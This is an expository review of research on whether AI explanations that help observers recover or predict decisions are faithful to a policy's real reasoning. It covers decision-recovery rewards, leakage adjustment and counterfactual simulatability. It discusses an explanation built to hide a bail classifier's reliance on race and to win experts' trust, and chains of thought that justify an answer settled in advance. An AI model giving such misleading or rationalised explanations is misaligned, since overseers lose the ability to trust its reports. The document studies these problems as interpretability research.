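# Whether Explanations That Improve Decision Accuracy Reflect the Policy's Actual Reasoning

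## What it means for an explanation to be faithful to a policy

In machine learning, a policy is whatever turns a situation into a decision. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to take actions that earn it reward, and its policy is the learned rule for choosing the next action. The term also applies to a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it, when the model answers a multiple-choice question. The information a policy uses to decide is its context. *Policy-to-Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model to explain the decisions of other systems and uses the same terms for both cases. For a game-playing agent, the decision is an action and the context is the sequence of earlier states, actions and rewards. For a language model, the decision is the option it picks and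 the context is the question. A decision can also be to do nothing. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies an assistant that follows a conversation among several people and must choose at each point whether to speak or stay silent, and either choice needs a reason.

Here, an explanation is a text that gives reasons for a decision, such as "the agent retreated because its health was low and two enemies stood nearby." Much of the theory was developed for other kinds of explanation, such as heat-maps that score each word of an input by its importance, or short lists of if-then rules that imitate a larger system, but it also applies to text. People want explanations because the policies in question are mostly large neural networks, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from millions or billions of parameters. But a language model will give a sensible-sounding reason for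 almost any decision. Yang and colleagues note that it can do so from its general knowledge of the world, so a good reason may not be based on the policy that made the decision at all.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard vocabulary for this problem. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process by which the model reached its decision. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations. It learns to write what a person would have written, but nothing in its training ties its text to the model whose decisions it explains. They also describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together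 with a persuasive account of how the model arrived at it. If the account is wrong, its persuasiveness makes matters worse. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, similarly warns that an innocuous explanation can hide a model's reliance on race or gender.

Usefulness is distinct from both faithfulness and plausibility. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) calls it utility, meaning whether the explanation helps people do what they set out to do. An explanation can have utility even if it gives a false account of the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that explains its outputs by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong.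 Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they accept the correct outputs more often and perform better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Their performance improves only because the explanations are more plausible when the outputs are correct.

From this they draw two rules for testing faithfulness. The test should not use human ratings of an explanation's quality, because people who could already tell how the model reasons would not need the explanation. It also should not use correct answers supplied by humans. A policy's mistakes have causes just as its successes do, and a test that rewards explanations for pointing towards the right answer will give a lower score to a faithful explanation of an error.

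It is harder to say what a faithful explanation has to match. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the field has no agreed definition of a model's "reasoning process", so they instead identify the assumptions behind existing tests. One of these, the "model assumption", is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that were true, matching a policy's decisions would be enough to match its reasoning. They report that the literature relies on this assumption, but they don't argue that it holds. Sun notes that no one can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare an explanation with it, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions.

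Jacovi and Goldberg also reject the idea that an explanation is simply faithful or not. An explanation short enough to read is an approximation that loses information, so it will disagree with the model on some inputs, and a critic who looks for such an input will find one. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn". They would prefer that researchers say how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. This seems right, but a degree of faithfulness means little until someone says what the scale measures.

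### What an explanation can help someone get right

Most tests show an explanation to an observer, either a person or another model, and count how often the observer then answers correctly. Depending on the test, the observer has to solve the task itself, predict the policy's decision on the same input, or predict its decision on a changed input.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes several ways to test explanations. An explanation for doctors can be tested by whether they diagnose better with it. In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation and must reproduce the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, people also see the output and must say what would have to change in the input for the model to decide differently. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020)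 reverses this last task by showing people an edited input and asking what the model would now decide, which is easier to run in bulk than asking people to invent edits.

The correct answer and the policy's decision are easy to confuse, because a good policy usually decides correctly. Task accuracy is the share of decisions that match the correct answer, while policy agreement is the share of decisions inferred from explanations that match the policy's actual decision, right or wrong. If a policy gets 90 questions out of 100 right, an observer who knows the subject perfectly and ignores the explanations will agree with it 90 times. Only the ten mistakes distinguish an observer who has learnt about the policy from one who just knows the task. Hase and Bansal balanced their test items between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so that people could not succeed by guessing the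 true label.

An observer needs to know more about a policy to predict its decisions on changed inputs than to recover its decision on the original one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients' profiles differ only in age, and the model gives different answers, so age made the difference and a faithful explanation of either answer ought to mention it. An observer can recover the decision on the original patient by any route that leads to the right answer, but predicting the decision on the second patient requires knowing which facts the model's answer depends on. An altered case like the second patient is called a counterfactual input, and simulatability is the general term for how well an observer can predict a policy's decisions.

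### Where the text comes from

Explanations also differ in how they are produced, which limits what they can reveal. Here, x is the context, a is the decision and e is the explanation.

A language model may write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It draws an explanation e from p(e | x) and then a decision a from p(a | x, e), so the decision depends partly on the explanation, at least formally. A model may instead answer first, drawing a from p(a | x), and then write its reasons, drawing e from p(e | x, a). This explanation cannot have caused the decision and can only describe it, accurately or not. Explanations can also come from an external explainer, a separate model that writes about another policy's decisions. It draws e from q(e | x, a), or from q(e | x) if it does not see the decision.

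Yang and colleagues' explainer is of this external type, and they withhold the policy's decision from it. They reward the explainer when its text makes that decision easier to infer, so an explainer with access to the decision could earn the reward by restating it. This failure, called answer leakage, improves the observer's predictions even though the text contains no insight into the policy's reasons. Because the explainer is given only the situation in a new case, and not what the policy did, anything its text conveys about this particular policy must come from earlier training.

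A chain of thought seems the most likely of the three to be faithful because it is written before the decision, but a model can settle on an answer early and then write a justification for it. Sun and Mendi and Bent both cite evidence that this happens. Jacovi and Goldberg's caution that supposedly built-in interpretability needs to be tested therefore applies to chains of thought too. Explanations written after the decision can still be informative. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own answers helped observers predict those models better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The researchers interpret this as a sign that a model has some privileged knowledge of itself.

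Asking for a chain of thought can also change the policy. Mendi and Bent tested how Qwen3-8B, a language model that can run with or without written reasoning on the same parameters, decides whether to join a conversation. When it decided at once, it spoke up at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. When it reasoned first, that rate fell to 23.2%, but the share of necessary interventions it missed rose from 2.6% to 57.9%. For oversight, these are two different policies. Even if the reasoning text is faithful to the policy that reasons first, it doesn't explain the policy that decides at once.

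### An invented example: the loan policy

In this invented and simplified example, a bank's policy approves loan applicants from certain postcodes and refuses everyone else, regardless of income. The accompanying explanation, however, is that applicants above a certain income get the loan and those below it do not. Richer applicants mostly live in the approved postcodes, so postcode and income lead to the same decision in 95 of every 100 ordinary cases.

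A reader who believes the explanation and applies it to ordinary applicants will predict the policy's decision correctly 95% of the time. If the same reader sees only applicants for whom the cues conflict, those with high incomes from refused postcodes or low incomes from approved ones, every prediction will be wrong. The score falls from 95% to zero because the mix of cases changed, even though the policy and the explanation are the same.

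The income rule misdescribes how the policy decided all hundred of the ordinary cases, including the 95 it predicts correctly, so the explanation is not 95% faithful. It could still improve decisions. If income predicts repayment better than postcode does, a loan officer who follows the explanation will make better loans than the policy does, and task accuracy will rise even though the explanation is false. If the two rules agreed on all 100 cases, no test on ordinary applicants could tell them apart. The model assumption could hold in this example only if "the same predictions" included those for unusual applicants as well as ordinary ones, and even then two different computations can give the same output for every input.

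*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) studied explanations made of simple rules that imitate an opaque classifier. The usual measure of such rules is fidelity, the share of cases in which they give the same output as the classifier. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still be misleading, because acceptable features can stand in for prohibited ones when the two are correlated. They then built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, and an explanation of it that omitted both and cited factors such as earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation than when they saw the classifier's own rules.

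In the bail study, the substitute rules hid a real reliance on race, but a substitute model can also suggest a reliance that the original may not have. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the scores, found that this model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same dependence. That inference is invalid because a model can approximate COMPAS closely while using entirely different features, so ProPublica's model could not establish whether COMPAS depended on race.

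Researchers hold four main views about what evidence would show that an explanation is faithful. The most permissive requires that an observer be able to recover the policy's decision from the context and the explanation, which Yang and colleagues describe as faithfulness "from a functional and behavioral perspective". Mayne and colleagues instead require the explanation to help an observer predict what the policy will decide when the input changes. Mendi and Bent require the stated reason to have influenced the decision, so that changing the reasoning, or the fact it cites, would change what the policy does. The most demanding view is that only evidence from the policy's internal activations and parameters can show that the explanation describes the process that took place.

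## The view that recovering the decision is enough

A warehouse robot, a game-playing agent and a language model have little in common internally, so an explanation method that depends on a system's internal structure has to be rebuilt for each of them. The developer of a commercial system may also not let outsiders see its internals. But anyone who works with a system can record what it decides and in which situations. Yang and colleagues judge an explanation by decision recovery, which can be checked with these records alone.

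An explanation can be plausible and still fail this standard. A language model can give equally plausible reasons for an agent to move east or north, but only one of them will lead a reader to the agent's actual move. To produce the right one consistently without knowing which way the agent went, the explainer must have picked up something about how the agent's moves depend on its situation. The standard can also satisfy Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using correct answers, because the target is whatever the policy decided. When the policy makes a mistake, an explanation succeeds if it leads the reader to that mistake.

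However, an explainer that sees only the context x can make the decision easier to recover either because it has learnt from earlier decisions how this policy behaves, or because it does work on x that the reader could not do, such as solving an equation. Only knowledge of the policy supports a claim of faithfulness, and a recovery score does not distinguish that knowledge from skill at the task.

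In the abstract of their paper's first version, from February 2025, Yang and colleagues wrote that their method "even improves the accuracy of the decisions in original tasks". They dropped this claim about task accuracy from the version that appeared at ICLR in 2026 under the title *Translate Policy to Language*. There they make a claim about policy agreement instead, that readers predict the agent's true decisions more accurately.

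### How the explainer earns its reward

The explainer is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with eight billion parameters. For the battle game StarCraft, it receives four consecutive steps from one unit's history, with the last action hidden, and analyses what they suggest about the missing action. For multiple-choice questions, it receives the question and the options and is told to explain its reasoning without revealing which option it chose.

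A proxy model, which is another language model standing in for a human reader, then receives the context and the explanation. Yang and colleagues add a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the correct answer is", followed by each candidate decision in turn, and measure how strongly the proxy favours each candidate. They rescale these scores so that they sum to one, which gives a probability for every possible decision. They repeat the measurement after each sentence of the explanation. If a is the policy's actual decision and s₁ to sₖ are the first k sentences, the reward for sentence k is

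r(sₖ) = p(a | x, s₁, …, sₖ) − p(a | x, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁).

Suppose a question has four options and the proxy gives the actual decision a probability of 0.25 before it reads any explanation. The probability rises to 0.40 after one sentence and to 0.85 after two. The reward is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 for the first sentence and 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45 for the second. The total is 0.60, which is the final probability minus the starting one, because the middle value cancels out. The starting probability depends only on the context, so it is the same for every explanation of that case. The explainer therefore does best by making the final probability as high as it can, and the total reward doesn't depend on whether the reasons it gave were the policy's reasons.

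Scoring each sentence identifies which parts of the explainer's text helped. When Yang and colleagues gave a single reward at the end instead, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

A proxy model can also give the wrong option the highest score when the explanation is good, which unfairly lowers the explainer's reward. To correct this, Yang and colleagues collect the cases in which the proxy's top-scoring option was the actual decision, and use its score distributions from those cases to train a rectified flow. This type of generative model, also used in some image generators, learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data. Training mixes a noise vector z₀ with one of the proxy's score distributions, z₁, to give zₜ = t·z₁ + (1 − t)·z₀, with t between 0 and 1. The network receives zₜ and t, and learns to output z₁ − z₀, the straight direction from the noise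 to the distribution. To score a new explanation, it starts from fresh noise and follows the directions it has learnt until it reaches a distribution. The flow uses the last layer of a language model, so its output can depend on the content of the explanation and the context. Its scores then replace the proxy's in the reward formula, including for explanations on which the proxy failed.

In one published case, a woman slips on an egg roll that has lain on a restaurant floor for some time, and she sues the owner. The explanation stresses how long the egg roll had been there. The proxy nevertheless gave a score of 0.93 to the option that the floor was unsafe and only 0.07 to the correct option, which turns on the length of time. The flow gave the correct option 0.93. (Its four scores add up to about 1.17, so they are not strictly probabilities.)

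A model trained only on successes might learn to answer the questions itself and ignore the explanations. Yang and colleagues have good evidence against this. They had o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, sort the proxy's failures into sound explanations that the proxy had misread and bad explanations that pointed to a wrong decision. The flow ranked the actual decision highest for about 80% of the sound explanations but only about 5% of the bad ones, a gap that would be unlikely if it ignored the text.

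### Results against other training methods

To test the trained explainer, Yang and colleagues gave its explanations to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and counted how often that model inferred the recorded decision. They used StarCraft battles, professional questions in medicine, law, accounting and psychology from the MMLU benchmark, and mathematical word problems from MathQA. The simplest baseline was an explainer trained only by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate a set of good explanations.

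| Share of decisions recovered | StarCraft | MMLU | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.582 | 0.689 | 0.667 |
| Rewards straight from the proxy, no flow | 0.640 | 0.703 | 0.694 |
| Best other training method | 0.722 | 0.753 | 0.763 |
| Full method | 0.764 | 0.772 | 0.804 |
| Full method, stated decisions hidden | 0.743 | 0.754 | 0.768 |

The last row tests for answer leakage. The explainer is not given the decision, but it can predict it and include the prediction in its text. Hiding every explicit statement of the decision from GPT-4o lowered the scores by at most 3.6 points, and the method still outperformed its strongest competitors under the same masking. The scores therefore do not depend on the explainer's text stating the prediction. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4o could usually still infer the decision from the remaining reasoning. In mathematics this is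 almost unavoidable, since a complete derivation determines the answer even when the last line is hidden.

They also recruited 45 people, who each read explanations of three MathQA problems and said which answer each explanation was leading to. People recovered the recorded answer 89.2% of the time with the full method, against 63.5% and 59.1% with two rival methods. Around 60% judged the full method's explanations the most logically sound. With up to 135 answers per method, a gap of 26 points is too large to be chance. The question was also well worded, because it directed people to the explanation rather than to their own view of the problem. But the study covered only mathematics, so it provides no evidence about how well people would do with the StarCraft explanations.

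### Whose decisions the explanations recover

The StarCraft decisions come from a real policy. Yang and colleagues trained a team of agents with MAPPO, a multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithm, and recorded what the agents did. For MMLU and MathQA, the "decisions" appear to be the answer keys, since the appendix describes no model whose answers they recorded. According to the appendix, o1-mini wrote the good training explanations from each question and its correct answer, and the bad ones from a wrong answer picked at random.

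If so, policy agreement and task accuracy are equal on both benchmarks, and the data contain no policy mistakes for an explanation to account for. In one problem from the human study, a shopkeeper gives a 5% discount and still makes a profit of 31.1%, and the reader must find the profit without the discount. If the article cost 100, it sold for 131.1, which is 95% of the undiscounted price of 138, so the answer is 38%. One of the explanations shown to participants contains an algebra error and ends at 33.1%, which is not among the options. A reader who follows it accurately will choose "None of these", which counts as a failure. But the explanation could be entirely faithful to a model that made the same error and chose "None of these".

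This makes sense of the claim in the February 2025 abstract. If the training works, an explainer rewarded for leading readers to correct answers will improve their decisions on the task. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) explicitly pursue this aim in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. They train a model to predict what a human reader will decide after seeing a text and an explanation, and reward the explainer with the logarithm of the predicted probability that the reader decides correctly. In their main task, people judge whether a person or an AI wrote a short post. Their setup resembles that of Yang and colleagues on MMLU and MathQA, but Shu and colleagues present their explanations as decision support and do not claim that they are faithful.

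Yang and colleagues can reply that their method also beat supervised fine-tuning on StarCraft, where there is a policy to explain, and that the gain there, 18.2 points, was larger than on MMLU or MathQA. The method doesn't require an answer key either. Someone could train the explainer to recover a language model's actual answers, including its mistakes. That is a fair defence of the method, but until someone runs that experiment, the published MMLU and MathQA results can't support a claim about any language model's reasoning.

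Even on StarCraft, the reasons originally came from o1-mini, a language model, rather than from the policy. Before the reward training, the explainer learnt to imitate explanations that o1-mini had written after being told the correct action. Without this stage, the StarCraft score fell from 0.764 to 0.457. Much of the explainer's skill therefore depends on o1-mini's guesses about why the agent acted as it did, which the reward training then refined.

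### What the reader could have guessed anyway

GPT-4o knows a good deal of law and medicine, so it may be able to infer some decisions without an explanation. Measuring how much the explanations add requires also asking it to infer the decisions from the contexts alone, but Yang and colleagues report no such condition. Their supplementary experiments vary the flow's noise setting, remove the supervised stage and corrupt some of the rewards, but always include an explanation. We therefore can't tell how much of the 0.772 on MMLU is due to the explanations. StarCraft has the same problem, because a unit may often repeat its last action. In one published example, the correct move is to attack an enemy that the unit was already attacking, so a reader could have got it right by guessing that the unit would continue.

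Shu and colleagues' experiments suggest how large this effect can be. With the explanations they collected before any training, people identified the source of a post 51.3% of the time, barely above chance, while a language model simulating a participant did so 76.4% of the time. Shu and colleagues suggest that the model could already recognise AI-written text. Their final experiment did include a group who saw no explanation. That group scored 50.2%, against 63.8% for people with the trained explanations, so they can attribute the gain to the explanations.

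Every explainer in Yang and colleagues' comparison was tested with the same evaluator on the same cases, which is the best answer to this objection. GPT-4o's own knowledge was available in all conditions, so it cannot explain why one explainer scored 0.772 and another 0.689. This shows that the text made a difference, but not that the better text gave GPT-4o any new information. The weaker explanations may have led GPT-4o to wrong answers on cases it would have got right unaided, in which case 0.689 could be lower than its score with no explanation. Subtracting a no-explanation baseline, as is usual in tests of simulatability, would settle whether the better text helped or the weaker text did harm.

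### What the error theorem bounds

Yang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for the flow. They assume that there is a true distribution p of human judgements about which decision an explanation supports, and that the proxy's distribution is p plus random noise. The noise is Gaussian, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σᵣ on the score of each decision. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. With |A| possible decisions, their bounds are

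without the flow: error ≤ ε′ + √|A| · σᵣ

with the flow: error ≤ ε + L · √|A| · |σ − σᵣ|

Here ε and ε′ are the errors each model makes in fitting its training data, σ is the standard deviation of the noise from which the flow starts, and L, assumed to be about 1, limits how far the flow can stretch distances. Researchers cannot remove the proxy's noise, but they can choose σ. If they choose it close to σᵣ, the second term nearly vanishes.

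The experiments do not fit this account well. Suppose there are four options, so that √|A| = 2, and the proxy's noise is 0.1. Apart from fitting error, the bound is 0.2 without the flow. With the flow, it is zero if σ is also 0.1, but Yang and colleagues set σ to 1, which gives 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. For scores between 0 and 1, that is a much worse guarantee than having no flow. They also tried values of σ² from 0.5 to 5 and found that accuracy hardly changed, with StarCraft scores between 0.761 and 0.772. The bound more than triples over that range in this example, so it can't explain the steady results, though Yang and colleagues take them as support for their analysis.

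The proof also wrongly sets the distance between the proxy's distribution and the human one to zero, on the grounds that the noise averages out. The noise does average to zero, but it still moves individual points, and the accompanying lemma gives the distance as √|A| · σᵣ. With that value, the bound with the flow is ε + √|A| · σᵣ + L · √|A| · |σ − σᵣ|. For equal fitting errors, this is never smaller than the bound without the flow, even when σ is chosen perfectly.

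The assumption about the noise is also doubtful. Random errors cancel out over many cases, but a proxy that knows more than its human readers will err consistently in the same direction. Shu and colleagues trained one version of their explainer on decisions made by a language model instead of people. It raised human accuracy only to 55.2%, compared with 63.8% for the version trained on real human decisions. Yang and colleagues' method lost only about three points on MMLU when they corrupted its rewards, but they flipped 3% of the rewards at random, which produces the kind of error that cancels out.

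Even with a repaired proof and a confirmed assumption, the theorem would bound the distance between the flow's scores and human judgements of where an explanation leads, which does not involve the policy's reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the general problem. A reward model has access only to the text, not to the computation behind a decision, so it can favour a plausible explanation over a faithful one.

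Yang and colleagues reasonably answer that human judgement is only the measuring instrument, and that the reward provides the link to the policy because it always concerns the decision the policy actually made. The flow's practical value also doesn't depend on the theorem. Removing the flow lowered scores by 12.4 points on StarCraft, 6.9 on MMLU and 11.0 on MathQA.

### Reasons that the reward cannot tell apart

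Another published StarCraft example shows that rewarding explanations for recovering the decision can correct the predicted move without making the reasons more specific. The agent moved north. Before the reward training, the explainer predicted that the unit would move east, to restore its formation or reach "a more advantageous state". Afterwards it predicted that the unit would move north, for a better vantage point or to avoid threats, and perhaps for better cover or a clearer line of sight. Yang and colleagues present this as an improvement supported by solid evidence. But the states they recorded list positions, health and weapon cooldowns, with nothing about cover or terrain. The new reasons are as generic as the old ones and would fit a move south equally well. The reward still rises because a reader can now recover the move from the explanation.

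Yang and colleagues accept that they give up direct analysis of internal mechanisms. They call this a pragmatic trade-off because one method can then cover many kinds of system, and it "guarantees behavioral (functional) faithfulness", which they say is often the main concern where safety is at stake. "Guarantees" is too strong, since people who read the explanations still get about a quarter of the StarCraft decisions wrong. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't explain random actions, which have no consistent rationale. Still, the trade-off is sensible for some purposes. A person who works beside a robot and needs to know what it will do next may not care whether the stated reason is the real one, as long as the prediction is reliable.

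For other purposes, decision recovery is irrelevant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a measure of faithfulness must be justified by what the explanation is about, what the rules require it to disclose, and the purpose of disclosing it. The paper's case study is the adverse action notice, in which a US lender tells applicants why it refused them credit. Applicants who open the notice already know the decision and need only the reason from it. A notice could score perfectly on decision recovery and still give a false reason.

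### Explanations of human choices

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) use a similar reward to train a model to predict human decisions in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*. Their data come from more than 14,000 choices between gambles. In one, option A pays $27 for certain, and B pays $25 with 90% probability and $92 with 10% probability. About 71% of participants chose B. A language model reasons in writing about each problem and then predicts the share of people who will choose B. Its main reward is one minus the absolute error, so a prediction of 65% here would receive a reward of 1 − |0.65 − 0.71| = 0.94.

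The target here is real behaviour, including any departures from what a rational gambler would do, so the problem of the answer key does not arise. However, the target is a proportion, and an account of why 71% of people chose B need not describe how any one of them reasoned. Unlike Yang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues also trained other copies of the same model to predict the shares directly, without reasoning. On new problems, the mean squared error was 0.0148 with reasoning and 0.0144 without, a typical miss of about 12 percentage points in both cases. Giving explanations did not make the model meaningfully less accurate, but its accuracy is no evidence for the explanations, because a model that gives no reasons predicts just as well.

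The reasoning affected the predictions of the model that wrote it. Zhu and colleagues took the trained model's reasoning, removed the final prediction and gave the rest to the original, untrained model, whose error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212. When the trained model had to continue from the untrained model's reasoning, its error rose from 0.0148 to 0.0695. Reasoning from the copies trained to predict directly did not help the untrained model in this way. The trained model's reasoning therefore contains information useful for prediction, but some of this may be answer leakage, because one of the five common kinds of step in the reasoning was a statement of a prediction, and the researchers removed only the final formatted one. In a separate test, 20 volunteers, mostly researchers and graduate students, found the trained model's reasoning more reasonable than the untrained model's in 61.5% of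 comparisons, which is evidence that it is plausible.

The most informative experiments replace the human data with choices generated by a known rule, so the true reason is known. Under one rule, the simulated population always chose the option with the higher expected value, which is the average of its payouts weighted by probability. After training on these choices, the model cited expected value most often. It cited risk aversion second most often, although risk aversion had played no part in producing the choices.

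Another rule depended only on complexity. If one option had a single possible outcome and the other had two, two-thirds of the simulated people chose the simpler one, whatever the amounts or probabilities. The model learnt to predict these choices with a reward of about 0.97 out of 1, though a constant guess of 50% would earn 0.83 on this kind of problem. During training, aversion to complexity, the only true reason, rose from about 16th to about 6th place among the reasons the model gave. The model's reward was close to the maximum, but it still mostly cited reasons that had no effect on the choices.

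Zhu and colleagues attribute the false reasons to the prompt, which still described the task as one about human psychology, and they emphasise that the true reason was rising in the ranking. When they trained the model on random choices, its reasoning degenerated into gibberish in several languages, so the reward seems to help keep the text meaningful when there is something to predict. These points show that the reward moves explanations in the right direction, but too weakly to displace reasons the model was already inclined to give. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that psychologists should pay more attention to rational accounts of behaviour, because expected value and risk aversion dominated the model's explanations of real human choices. But the model also cited risk aversion for a population that had none, so the frequency of a reason in its explanations is poor evidence that people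 act on it.

The explainer is also limited by the reasons available to it. Zhu and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mostly brings out ideas already present in a language model. A model trained before psychologists had developed prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses, would probably not have discovered it from the reward. When they repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, it predicted human choices well without reasoning, with an error of 0.0162. With reasoning, the error was 0.0526, and its explanations rarely mentioned expected value. The smaller model could learn the pattern in people's decisions without being able to put it into words. An explainer faces the same difficulty if a game-playing agent relies on a regularity that nobody has named. The explainer can then earn its reward only by giving familiar reasons that happen to support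 the same moves.

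## The view that an explanation must predict decisions on changed inputs

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) argues that an explanation should let people infer how a model will answer new questions. In the paper's example, a language model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader who accepts this explanation will expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the rule it gave was not the rule it used, or was only part of it.

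Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation reveals the criteria by which a policy decides, so it should help an observer predict the policy's decisions on related inputs. They compare this with LIME and SHAP, two established methods that fit a simple model to predict a complex model's behaviour near a single input, and a written explanation can play the same role as the simple model.

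A hint at the original decision, which can be enough for decision recovery, is of little use in this test.

### Dealing with answer leakage

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to solve the leakage problem without changing the input. They studied models that answered questions and wrote explanations, and trained another language model as the observer. The observer predicted each answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both. They counted an explanation as leaking if the observer could predict the answer from it alone.

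Leaking explanations are too common to throw away. Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time on a task of judging how two sentences relate. They therefore measured how much the explanations improved on the input alone, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and took the average of the two gains:

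LAS = ½ × (gain with leaking explanations + gain with non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 100%. The other ten lower it from 60% to 50%. The ordinary average gain is 26 points, but the adjusted score is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 points.

The adjustment made a large difference. On the sentence task, one model's explanations let the observer predict 99.97% of its answers, but the adjusted gain was only 4.3 points. With another model's explanations, the observer was right 93.7% of the time, but the adjusted score was −15.8 because the explanations that did not leak tended to mislead. However, equal weighting means that if 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half the score.

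Changing the input is a more direct solution, because a model's explanation of one answer would not normally state its answer to a different question. Chen and colleagues had language models write new questions related to each explanation. People then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and set aside the questions for which it didn't. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the implied answer. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. It then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

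On yes/no questions, precision was about 80%, where guessing would give 50%. Precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with people's ratings of how plausible the explanations were, so plausibility did not indicate whether an explanation would predict the model's other answers. The test could also detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen.

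But Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation. Mayne and colleagues also object that some of the new questions mainly tested general knowledge. In one example, a model had compared weights to conclude that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the new question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even someone who knows exactly how the model reasons can't predict its answer without knowing what weight it assigns to a dollar bill.

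### How Normalized Simulatability Gain works

Mayne and colleagues' own test involves two models. The reference model answers a question and explains its answer, which makes the text a self-explanation. A predictor model then sees the question, the answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts how the reference model will answer the changed version. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure is

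NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictor's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33. The predictor was wrong 30 times in 100 and is now wrong 20 times, so the explanations removed a third of its errors. A rise from 0.85 to 0.95 is also ten points, but it removes two-thirds of the errors and scores 0.67. A score of 1 means the explanations make prediction perfect, and a negative score means they make it worse.

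The changed questions come mostly from real records. Six of the seven datasets are tables about people, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and employees who leave their jobs. Mayne and colleagues turned each row into a short description and asked for a yes/no prediction. For the changed version, they used another row from the same table that differed in at most two features. Earlier methods that edited one feature at a time could produce impossible records, such as a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause after 40. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, contains artificial dilemmas about self-driving cars.

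They tested 18 reference models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, all current in January 2026. They used 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset, 7,000 in all, and averaged the accuracies of five predictors.

The reference models' average accuracy ranged from only 39% to 67% on the six datasets with known answers. Their low accuracy is useful for testing faithfulness because a predictor that simply worked out the right answer would often fail to match the model, so the test measures agreement with the policy rather than task accuracy.

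### How much the explanations helped

Explanations improved prediction for all 18 models. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which is also a small model. Some of the results were:

| Reference model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
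| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Larger Qwen models scored higher, but the proprietary models' scores showed no clear relationship with size. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference to its score.

Even with the best explanations, the predictors were wrong nearly one time in five. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. To measure this, Mayne and colleagues sampled two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer. That predictor would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the explanations achieved about 35% for each, so randomness accounts for only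 a minority of the shortfall.

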